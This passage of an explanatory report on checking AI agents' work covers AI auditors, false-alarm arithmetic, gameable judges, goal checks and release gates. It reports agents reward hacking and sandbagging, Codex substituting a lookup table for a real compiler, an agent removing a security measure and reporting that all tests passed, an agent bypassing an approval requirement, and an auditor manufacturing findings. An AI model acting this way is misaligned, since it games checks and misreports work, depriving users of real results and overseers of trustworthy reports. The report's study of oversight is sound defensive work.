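*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of METR's auditors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the best auditor for reward hacking was GPT-5, which caught 98%. GPT-5 was also METR's best auditor in 2025, so most of the rise from 87% probably comes from differences in the runs or the procedure, not from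 a better model. The 87% is based on at most 103 natural cases, so its margin of error is at least six points either way. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs, so a new model may not be usable as an auditor.

Results also vary a lot between datasets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six sources. The best had a 96% chance of rating a random case of reward hacking above a random clean one, but false-alarm rates at the same threshold ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. The four strongest models with results on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sources with long agent trajectories, than on the others, and the share of reward hacking they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these sources also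 differ in other ways, such as the type of task. Even so, a good score on short examples, like GPT-5's as a judge of contest programs in EvilGenie, is weak evidence of how well a model will judge an agent that has worked for hours.

A company that changes its AI auditor also needs to reset its threshold for raising alarms. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* summarises an experiment in which researchers inserted known failures, such as exposed passwords, into coding sessions and had models rate their severity across 2,904 trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more harshly and Claude models more leniently. A threshold chosen for one could therefore give reviewers too many alarms when used with the other, or miss real failures.

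### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent auditor will raise mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and cheat in 2% of them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the Transluce study of ordinary coding sessions, found severe overselling at about that rate. An auditor with 98% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 196 of the 200 runs with cheating. It would also flag 5% of the 9,800 honest runs, which is 490. The share of alarms that are right is

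$$\frac{196}{196 + 490} \approx 29\%.$$

In general, if $b$ is the share of runs with cheating, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

The table holds the detection rate at 98% and varies the other two. The lowest cheating rate, about one coding task in 400, matches OpenAI's estimate for seriously unwelcome behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest is close to the rates in AISI's hacking tests.

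| Runs with cheating | Alarms that are right, 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5% | 20% | 71% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 12% | 73% | 93% | 99% |

An auditor that works well on a hard benchmark, where agents often cheat, may be nearly useless for flagging cheating in everyday work, where cheating is rarer. Cutting false alarms would help far more than raising the detection rate from 98% to 100%, but a stricter threshold for flagging usually lets more cheating through.

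The auditor still saves work in the 2% case. A person would have to read all 10,000 runs to find the 200 with cheating, but only 686 to find 196 of them. At ten minutes a run, that is about 114 hours instead of 1,667. The greater danger is that reviewers will stop looking closely when seven in ten alarms are false. This seems to have happened at Anthropic. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left the flawed environments in use.

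A second verifier can filter the alarms before a person sees them. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones, 176 real and 49 false alarms remain, so 78% are real. But this assumes that the second verifier's errors are independent of the first's. If the same innocent features mislead both, and the second rejects only half of the false alarms, 245 false alarms remain and only 42% of the alarms are real.

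Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require knowing which alarms are right. If a share $a$ of all runs triggers an alarm, then

$$b = \frac{a - f}{d - f}.$$

With 686 alarms in 10,000 runs, this gives $(0.0686 - 0.05)/(0.98 - 0.05) = 2\%$, the true rate in the example. But the method needs an accurate value of $f$. If the real false-alarm rate were 6% and the company believed it was 5%, there would be 784 alarms and the estimate would be 3.1%, about one and a half times the true rate.

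### Honest failures that look like cheating

The false-alarm rate depends on what the honest runs look like. An agent that fails and mistakenly reports success leaves a trajectory much like a cheating agent's, with both a high visible score and poor work. Kezendirane (2026) studied this problem in *Hacking or Just Failing?* with a task in which an agent must match orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking an order complete without doing the work. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying it and undoing the suspicious steps to see whether they had raised the score.

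In 60 runs, a small Llama model tried to cheat 14 times and failed honestly 35 times. When the same model was used as a monitor, one set of instructions led it to catch 13 of the 14 cheats but also flag 20 of the 35 honest failures. With different instructions, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four cheats. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was far better at the task, caught nine cheats and flagged one honest failure. Rewording the instructions reduced one kind of error but increased the other, while using a more capable model reduced the total. A simple program with two rules, one for each known way of cheating, caught all 14 cheats and flagged one honest failure.

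The numbers are small and the models are weak, but the results suggest that a false-alarm rate measured on clearly harmless runs, as in METR's main test, could be too low for a company whose agents often fail without cheating. The company should probably use rules for the types of cheating that rules can recognise, and use the AI judge only for the rest.

### How an agent can game its judge

Unlike a fixed rule, an AI judge can be swayed by the text it reads, and the agent wrote much of that text. A confident report, a long and complicated answer or wording that echoes the grading criteria may raise the score without improving the work. The Qwen team's early website judges, for example, rewarded longer and longer code. The transcript of an agent's work can sway a judge too. Hall and Thompson quote METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, when it helped to analyse the Hugging Face incident, often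 "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

One remedy is to give the AI judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes a Meta benchmark in which agents use email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. In one task, the agent must arrange to view a property with a friend, and update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. Human annotators list the actions each task requires. The verifier compares this list only with the agent's actions that change something, such as sending a message. It does not check how the agent searches for information. Fixed rules check that the agent used the right tools, contacted the right person, acted in an allowed order and met any deadline. An AI judge compares only the flexible parts, such as the wording of a message.

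Froger and colleagues tested this verifier on 450 trajectories that people had labelled, alongside an AI judge that decided everything itself.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Passes that were right | Good runs that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Rules with an AI judge for text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Nearly half of the runs that the judge passed on its own were failures. Training on its verdicts would have rewarded bad work about as often as good work.

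Froger and colleagues report that the combined verifier was also subject to "judge-hacking", and it now includes checks against hacking in the part that compares text. The fixed rules also limit the damage, because a message that the judge accepts still fails if the agent sends it to the wrong person. But agents can still game the wording of the message, and 450 labelled trajectories are few compared with the number of attempts a model makes during training. The 99% might not hold over a long run of reinforcement learning against the same verifier.

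A verifier can also learn to game its judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for its results on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Under each reward, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and picked the better one. The training also had to include models with nothing to find. When these made up half of the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. These results support the earlier warning about rewarding a verifier for each fault it reports.

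### Testing the verifier

A verifier can be tested on work whose faults are already known, such as work containing Sion and April's 46 planted faults. A person or a simple program can then see whether the verifier was right, so testing it doesn't require an endless chain of checkers.

Known-bad samples can be very easy to make. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers for office work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They had coding models write 603 small checking programs, and every one gave full marks to the correct answer. Then, for each of 38 tasks, they changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but counted it as one item among many, so the total score fell by 0.4% to 10.7%. Shi and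 colleagues recommend a strict pass or fail on the central facts, with partial credit only for the rest.

Their other checks were just as simple. They gave an AI judge three identical copies of the same work, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. They also gave a judge a financial memo known to be perfect, and it awarded half marks. The text-extraction software had left out the memo's charts, yet the judge still gave credit for them. The score rose to 0.98 after a model that could read images processed the charts. A company could run all these checks in an afternoon before trusting a judge with real work.

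*Mutation testing* makes known-bad samples automatically. A program makes many small changes to working code, such as replacing "at least" with "more than", and runs the verifier's tests on each altered version, or mutant. The mutation score is

$$\frac{\text{mutants that fail at least one test}}{\text{mutants that behave differently from the original}}.$$

The denominator of a mutation score excludes mutants that behave the same as the original program, though no method can always identify them. Sion and April excluded any mutant that the visible and held-out tests all missed, which could also have removed mutants that exposed real gaps shared by every set of tests. The producer's tests had a mutation score of 95.2%, and the two-stage Sonnet verifier's had 99.3%. The producer's tests still missed about 15% of the planted faults, so a score in the nineties doesn't guarantee thorough tests.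 Mutants are small random changes that tend to break a program in obvious ways, whereas the planted faults affected subtle interactions between features.

A verifier also has to accept known-good samples. In Sion and April's study, the reference program served as one and exposed the false oracles. But it is an imperfect standard, because if it happens to accept something the specification leaves open, a test that wrongly requires that behavior will look valid.

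The producer can also help by disputing the verifier's results. In one booking run of Sion and April's study, the producer pointed out that the reported errors came from the harness calling the tests incorrectly, and it left its program unchanged. This is how the researchers learned of the defect. The invalid tests didn't make any program faulty, but a less confident producer might well have changed correct code to satisfy them. A producer can also dispute a valid result to get its work accepted, so someone else has to settle disputes. Sion and April think the harness should not have counted tests it could not run, which would have made this dispute unnecessary.

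The number of samples limits how much any of these methods can prove. If a verifier catches all $n$ planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A verifier that caught all 46 could still miss up to about 6% of faults. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 planted faults with no misses, and those faults would have to resemble the ones its agents make.

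That last condition is the hardest to meet. Kezendirane's Gemini monitor caught all ten scripted examples of the two known ways of cheating. Kezendirane then tested a third way, which the instructions did not name, in which the agent added easy, irrelevant orders to its list and completed them to raise the percentage. Gemini flagged none of 30 such runs, although its instructions for some of the tests defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but classed them as an unfinished task. The small Llama monitor flagged all 25 runs in the larger of the two tests, but its explanations described things that had not happened, so the verdicts alone would have made it look like the more trustworthy monitor.

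## Checking the overall goal instead of each output

Even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can approve a failed job if it checks only the individual pieces of work. An *output check* judges one piece, such as a function, a file or a subtask. A *goal check* judges whether the whole result achieves what the user wanted, within the limits the user set.

### A data migration that passes every step

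Suppose a shop asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records into a new database and then delete the old one. The agent splits the job into four steps, and each step passes its check.

| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Export the records | The file contains 10,000 records |
| Convert them to the new format | Every record has a valid format |
| Load them into the new database | No errors occur, and no two customers have the same email address |
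| Delete the old database | The storage space is free |

The new database identifies customers by email address. When the loading program finds an address already there, it treats the incoming record as an update and overwrites the existing one. But 300 customers share an address with a relative, whose record overwrites theirs. The new database ends up with 9,700 customers, and the last step deletes the only complete copy. Counting the customers before deleting anything would have revealed the loss.

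Here the cause was an interaction between two steps, because the export allowed shared addresses and the loading program did not. Passing steps can also add up to a failure for other reasons:

- *Side effects.* The accounts department was still reading invoices from the old database when the agent deleted it.
- *Omitted requirements.* Nobody wrote down that the shop must remember which customers had refused marketing emails, so no step copied that information.
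- *A wrong specification.* The instructions said that every customer has a unique email address. A program could follow them perfectly and still lose records, because the assumption about the shop's customers is false.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also notes that interactions can cause accidents even when every controller in a system works as designed.

Small errors within steps are a separate problem. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that if errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only $0.99^{100} \approx 36.6\%$ of the time. They propose having several models perform every step and vote on the result. Voting can reduce errors within a step, but it would not have saved the 300 records, because each step in the migration did what it was supposed to do.

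### SpecBench

SpecBench measures how often agents build programs whose features work separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues set 30 tasks in which an agent writes a whole system from a specification. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines, for a reader of a common data format, to about 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system. An average task has 59 visible tests, which mostly check one feature each, and 93 held-out tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups. A held-out test may need all three in one query.

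The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with models from several Chinese companies. Nearly all of them scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied much more.

The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues looked at the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Between the smallest and largest tasks, that comes to

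$$27 \times \log_{10}\frac{110{,}000}{1{,}500} \approx 50 \text{ points}.$$

The abstract of *SpecBench* gives a similar figure, 28 points, as if it applied to the gap in general. Size also explains only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 50 features form 1,225. But the larger tasks also have fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks with more than 25,000 lines average 54 visible tests and tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines average 53, although the larger programs are about nine times as long. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from how the benchmark's designers allocated the tests.

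Models with lower scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps, and even the strongest models had some gap. General ability does not fully explain the gaps, however, because Claude Code's was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried, which is large for an agent running such a capable model. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened. The models tested are now several generations old, so current agents may do better.

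The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Codex worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input and returned the stored answer, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

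Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, the agent built the features as separate pieces that did not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table.

Letting the agent see some tests that combine features had mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such tests help an agent that could build the combined features but had no reason to, but can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it.

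They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 programs from a standard test collection, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It compiled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

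Zhao and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. I think it is better described as an omitted requirement, though the result for the user is the same. The developers never used SpecBench's visible tests, so the compiler could not have been fitted to them.

### Superficial checks in teams of agents

Dividing a job among several agents creates more pieces to check and more handovers. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts read records of agent teams at work and identified 14 ways in which they fail. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification, which includes three of the 14. An AI model then labelled 1,642 records from seven systems.

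| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The team stops too early | 6.2% |
| The team does not check the result, or checks only part of it | 8.2% |
| The team checks the result but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

Together they make up 23.5% of the failures. Many of the teams had a reviewing agent, but its checks were superficial. One team wrote a chess program, and its reviewers confirmed that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess.

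Cemri and colleagues report that adding a check on the overall objective to one of these systems raised its success rate by 15.6 points. Their detailed results describe a redesign of the whole review loop, which raised the rate from 25.0% to 40.6% on 32 tasks, or from 8 tasks to 13. Even if the new version solved every task the old one had solved, plus five more, all five differences would favor the same version by chance about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$). The result is encouraging, but the experiment is too small to establish how much a goal check helps, and it doesn't separate the goal check from the other changes to the loop.

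The shares in the table are also weak evidence about causes, because flawed verification appeared in successful runs too. They have changed between versions of the study, so *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking handovers between agents, leaves out the frequencies of individual failures.

### Later studies of agent teams

Several later studies applied the same list of failures to other kinds of work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in online services. In three sets of runs, incorrect verification appeared in 66%, 83% and 94% of the failures, but in only 14%, 43% and 50% of the successes. The association is strong, but some of it may be circular, because anyone who knows that a diagnosis was wrong will readily conclude that the agent checked it badly.

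Jha and colleagues also give an example of how good evidence about one part of a system can mislead. A shop holds a flash sale, and each service passes on slightly more traffic than it receives until the database at the end of the chain runs out of memory. The database's own logs make it look like the source of the fault, but restarting it would not help because the extra traffic would still arrive. In their system, an AI model diagnoses one service at a time, while an ordinary program keeps track of the whole chain and has the model reconsider a service when its neighbours' diagnoses change.

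In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a new list of failure types from 3,211 failed debates between agents, then compared those debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. Agents kept a wrong view of the problem even after being corrected in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. They agreed prematurely in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. The labelling model was not told that the 500 successful debates had succeeded, which reduces the risk of circularity.

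These results suggest that agreement among agents is a poor substitute for a goal check, because a team can agree on the answer to the wrong question. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents search for evidence lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

Other work shows that stronger models and stricter reviewers do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents that could consult a stronger model still often failed at verification on SWE-bench, and some ignored the advice. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a team searching for mathematical proofs in which every reviewer had to approve and a technical error counted as a rejection. The system stored the reviewers' criticism for later attempts, so mistaken criticism could mislead those attempts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across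 Boundaries?* (2026) describes a failure it calls "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem and nothing happens as a result.

Some of the original group have since moved away from a single fixed list. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had AI models write a separate list of failures for each of six types of work. On average, two lists shared only 14% of their combined entries. An agent fixing bugs solved 60% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks when it reviewed its work in free text, 68% with the original list and 70% with a list written for that system, so most of the benefit came from having a list at all. Still, the low overlap suggests that a general checklist will miss failures specific to the job, such as a physics answer that is numerically consistent but breaks a physical law.

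All these frequencies are rough. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges can disagree about why a run failed even when they have the same material and definitions.

### Turning a goal into something checkable

No single test can capture a goal like "move our customers to the new database". Several kinds of check can each cover part of it.

*End-to-end scenarios* follow a real use from start to finish. For example, a tester could log in as an existing customer, find last year's order and return an item. Each scenario tests many parts of the system together, as SpecBench's held-out tests do, but testers can't try every combination.

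*Properties that must always hold* can cover every record. If $C_{\text{old}}$ is the set of customers in the old database, the shop could require

$$\text{orders}_{\text{new}}(c) = \text{orders}_{\text{old}}(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C_{\text{old}}.$$

A program can check this for all 10,000 customers without information about how the agent moved them. The choice of property matters, because if the shop required only that the new database contain 10,000 customers, an agent could pass by adding 300 empty accounts.

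*Forbidden outcomes* are results that would make the work unacceptable whatever else it achieved. For example, one customer must never see another's orders, and nobody may delete the old database until the comparison above has passed. A user can often state such limits without knowing the design. Testing what a program must refuse to do would also have exposed the fault in the Claude-written compiler.

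*Limits on side effects* specify what the agent may change. The verifier records the state of the shop's systems before and after the job and looks for changes outside the new database. This could catch the missing invoices even if nobody had thought to test the accounts department's software. It also catches harm unrelated to the quality of the result, such as when the agent deletes another team's file in Gray Swan's example.

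*The user's own verdict* is the only one of these checks that can show that the specification itself was wrong. It is slow, however, and a user sees only a small part of the work. If the shop's owner looked up 20 customers at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 3% who were missing would be

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%.$$

With 100 customers it would be about 95%. So a user's time is better spent deciding what should count as success and trying unusual cases than repeating checks a program can do for every record.

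### VeriMAP and local checks derived from the goal

A goal check at the end of a long job finds a fault late and may not show where it came from. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system designed to take the overall goal into account at every step. A planning model divides the task into subtasks and writes checks for each one, based on what the later steps and the final answer need. Some checks are short programs and others are instructions for an AI judge. A cheaper model then does the subtasks without seeing the overall task. If a subtask fails any check, the model gets up to three attempts before the planner writes a new plan.

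One of their examples is this equation:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0.$$

The problem is to find a value of $x$ that is never a solution, whatever the value of $a$. Rearranging gives

$$a = -\frac{x^4 + x^3 - 2x^2}{x^4 - 3x^2 - 4},$$

and the bottom of the fraction is zero when $x = 2$ or $x = -2$. It is tempting to conclude that neither value can be a solution. But at $x = -2$ the top is zero as well, and the original equation holds for every $a$. Only $x = 2$ is right.

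The model doing the subtask gave both values, and a general-purpose AI verifier that was given only the preceding step approved them. VeriMAP's plan had passed the original expression to this step, along with a check written as a program. The check caught the mistake, and the model corrected its answer.

The table compares VeriMAP with a similar system that used a general-purpose AI verifier. In both systems, GPT-4.1 planned the work and GPT-4o mini did the subtasks. The figures appear to be shares of all tasks, based on a comparison with the accuracy results.

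| Result | General verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming: solved | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Hard programming: wrong work approved | 71.6% | 23.0% |
| Hard programming: right work rejected | 0% | 21.6% |
| Olympiad maths: solved | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| Olympiad maths: wrong work approved | 65.4% | 55.4% |
| Olympiad maths: right work rejected | 1.4% | 1.0% |

On the programming tasks, the general verifier apparently approved everything. VeriMAP was much stricter, but it rejected about half of the correct programs, and only 45% of the programs it approved were correct. On the maths problems, about 94% of VeriMAP's wrong answers passed their checks. This is partly because the system stops as soon as the checks pass, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the checks could not catch.

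The planning did not always help much either. GPT-4.1 working alone solved 40.8% of the maths problems, almost as many as VeriMAP. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of questions about news articles correctly, compared with 84.4% for Sonnet alone.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that weak planners may write poor plans and poor checks. But if a strong planner misunderstands the goal, every local check will contain the same misunderstanding. In the migration, a planner that believed email addresses were unique would have written the same check that the faulty loading step passed. Checks derived from the goal therefore still need a final comparison with the goal that doesn't rely on the planner.

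### SpecGuard and contradictions in the task

Sometimes the task description and the tests contradict each other, so no program can satisfy both. Suppose the shop's instructions say that relatives may share an email address, but a test requires every address to be unique. Zhong and colleagues found with ImpossibleBench that an agent in this position often satisfies the test rather than the instructions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that removed a security measure the instructions said to keep, because a faulty test required its removal. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

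SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before the work begins. One AI agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a precise version of the intended behaviour in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. A third connects the two, so that each test applies to the right part of the specification. If $D$ is the description, $T$ the tests and $f$ any possible program, SpecGuard tries to prove

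$$\neg \exists f.\; \text{Spec}_D(f) \wedge \text{Test}_T(f),$$

which means that no program satisfies both. Keeping the tests from the first agent prevents a faulty test from influencing its reading of the description, much as Sion and April's verifier writes its first tests before seeing the program.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a majority vote of five AI judgements, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

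| Result | SpecGuard | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tasks wrongly declared free of conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Contradictory tasks left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks wrongly declared contradictory | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | \$0.26 | \$0.84 |

SpecGuard detected the remaining 57.0% of contradictions and produced a computer-checked proof for 51.1%. With Claude Fable 5, it detected 72.8%. Its main advantage over the judges was that it often left a task undecided instead of wrongly clearing it.

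A proof shows that the two Lean translations conflict, but it doesn't show that they match the original description and tests. When Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 translations behind successful proofs, they found 52 faithful, two weak and six wrong. Most of the errors they traced in SpecGuard's verdicts came from connecting the specification with the tests, and none came from the proof checker.

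Contradictions are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment. If 5% of a company's tasks were contradictory, SpecGuard with Sol would raise 28.5 correct alarms and 57 false ones per 1,000 tasks, so only a third of its alarms would be right. It found nine of 22 real contradictions from public software projects, wrongly cleared one and left 12 undecided.

SpecGuard compares only the values that go into and come out of a program, so it doesn't check side effects such as deleting a file. It also relies on the description being correct. If the shop's description and tests both included the incorrect rule that email addresses are unique, SpecGuard would find no contradiction, and the agent would lose the same 300 customers.

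### When nobody has fully stated the goal

People never write down everything they want, so a goal check is still a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it as to any other test. The studies above support this objection. More than 900 test programs did not cover a basic requirement for a compiler. In 51 of the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never specified, so even a careful reading could not have settled what the user wanted. The Qwen team also argued that tests cover only a small part of a user's intent.

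The objection is right, but some proxies are far better than others. SpecBench's 299 held-out tests for the compiler task don't come close to fully defining the programming language, but the real compiler scored higher on them than the table of stored answers did, which was not the case on the visible tests. A correct ranking is often enough for someone choosing between two pieces of work.

A verifier can also expose some of the gaps before the agent fills them with guesses, as Sion and April's did with the empty payment label. SpecGuard's undecided verdicts can help in the same way, since they sometimes mean that the description does not settle what a test requires. Stopping to ask the user about every task that SpecGuard flagged or left undecided would catch about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but it would also hold up about 24% of the sound ones.

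Some protections help even when nobody thought of a requirement. If the shop keeps the old database for three months, it can recover the missing customers, the invoices and the marketing preferences, although it had listed none of them as a risk. The check is still incomplete, but its gaps do less harm. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or publishing private data, lack this protection, so they need the most thorough goal checks beforehand.

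The objection is strongest when an agent can see the goal check and work towards passing it. When Zhao and colleagues made tests of combined features visible, the gap on some tasks stayed the same or grew. This is a reason to keep some scenarios hidden and to write new ones as users discover faults. None of these studies trained a model against a goal check for a long time, so they don't show how quickly the check would become a worse measure of what the user wanted.

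## Making release depend on independent evidence

A goal check protects nobody if the producer can skip it or if a failed result changes nothing. A *release gate* is a step that keeps people from using the work until someone has supplied stated evidence. Four conditions make a gate binding:

- Someone other than the producer settles what evidence is needed before the work starts. The agent that built the video game application agreed its criteria with the tester, so it could have argued for easy ones.
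- The producer cannot alter or waive the check. One agent in Transluce's study could, so it removed an approval requirement, added its changes and put the requirement back.
- Missing evidence counts as "not verified". A gate that looks only for failed tests gives the same clean result for a requirement that nobody tested as for one that passed.
- Someone has the authority to refuse the work. Otherwise a verifier can find a fault and the work goes out anyway.

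A company may need to release an urgent repair before all the evidence is in. A named person should make that decision, and the company should keep a record of what evidence was missing. If the producer's own process can grant the exception, the producer can bypass the evidence requirement.

### A contract for documents and payments

Sion and April propose a verification contract to meet the first condition. A specification describes what a system must do, while the contract lists what must be demonstrated before the system is accepted. For each requirement, the contract states *guarantees*, which are claims that a test could disprove, and the *required evidence*, meaning the methods and thresholds that would support those claims.

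They illustrate this with the documents and payments service from their experiment. One requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. One of the guarantees for this requirement is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, list, search or export. The evidence includes tests over long sequences of requests, and mutants of every access check, all of which the tests must catch.

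The payment requirement is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. The service recognises a retry by the label that the customer's app attaches to each payment. Sion and April's excerpt contains only the requirement, so the version below adds details from their study.

| Part of the contract | Payment requirement |
|---|---|
| First guarantee | Requests from one user with the same label create at most one transaction, even from different login sessions |
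| Second guarantee | Every payment that the service confirms appears exactly once |
| Required evidence | Tests over generated sequences of payments, timeouts and retries; all mutants of the label check caught |
| Open question | Is an empty label valid? |

The first guarantee is that $N(u,k) \le 1$ after any sequence of requests, where $N(u,k)$ is the number of transactions stored for user $u$ with label $k$. A service that never recorded a payment would satisfy this, so the contract needs the second guarantee, that $N(u,k) = 1$ once the service has confirmed the payment.

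An AI model may draft the contract, but a human has to approve it. Asking a human to approve the contract is more realistic than asking them to approve the code, because the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the length of the program. The contract lists the questions that the specification leaves open, so that nobody settles them without saying so.

The right questions may not come up. Sion and April's sample contract includes the question of whether an administrator may read all documents, but none of the verifiers in their experiment raised it. The verifiers received the specification directly, and the experiment produced no contracts or reports, so this part of the proposal is untested.

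### Frozen tests and returned counterexamples

Once a human has approved the contract, the verifier receives it along with the specification and a description of the program's interface, but not the code. It writes tests for each guarantee, including guarantees that something must never happen, such as refunding a payment the service never collected. These tests are then frozen, so the verifier can add new tests after reading the program but cannot change the existing ones.

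Suppose a test sends a payment, simulates a timeout and retries, and the service stores two transactions. The producer receives that sequence of events and the guarantee the service broke, but not the test itself. After the producer repairs the program, the verifier reruns all the frozen tests, since a repair can break something else. The number of rounds is limited, to three in the experiment, because a producer could otherwise patch one reported input after another and gradually fit its program to the hidden tests. The report lists any guarantee that is still broken after the last round as violated.

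The final report gives each requirement one of four statuses: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It also lists the methods behind each status and what they did not cover. In Sion and April's sample report, the documents requirement is verified, the payment requirement is violated, and the recommendation is to block the release. Retries that simultaneously reach different copies of the service are listed as not verified, because the test environment did not model them.

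That entry would matter even after the producer fixed the retry, because every test would pass but a company running several copies of the service would still have no evidence that customers pay only once. Sion and April avoid combining the results into a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for weighing such different kinds of evidence. The report ends with a recommendation based on the contract's thresholds, and a human decides whether to release.

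### Gaps that testing cannot close

Sion and April divide the distance between what a user wants and what happens in use into four gaps.

| Gap | Lies between | What their framework does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the user wants and the specification | A human approves the contract, and the verifier reports ambiguities |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The verifier gathers evidence |
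| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | The verifier's tests stay hidden from the producer |
| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | Experience after release leads to changes in the contract |

Verification can address only the conformance and evaluation gaps. A person who approves the contract judges that the specification captures what the user wants, and a person who accepts a risk listed as not verified makes a judgement about the environment. If the producer made either judgement, it would again be certifying its own work.

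The model gap often becomes visible only in use, as it did in the landing accident at Warsaw. In Sion and April's framework, an incident that contradicts an assumption becomes a new guarantee or a new open question. This comes too late for the first customer who pays twice, so a company might reasonably start with a small group of users.

### Fourteen correct programs blocked out of fifteen

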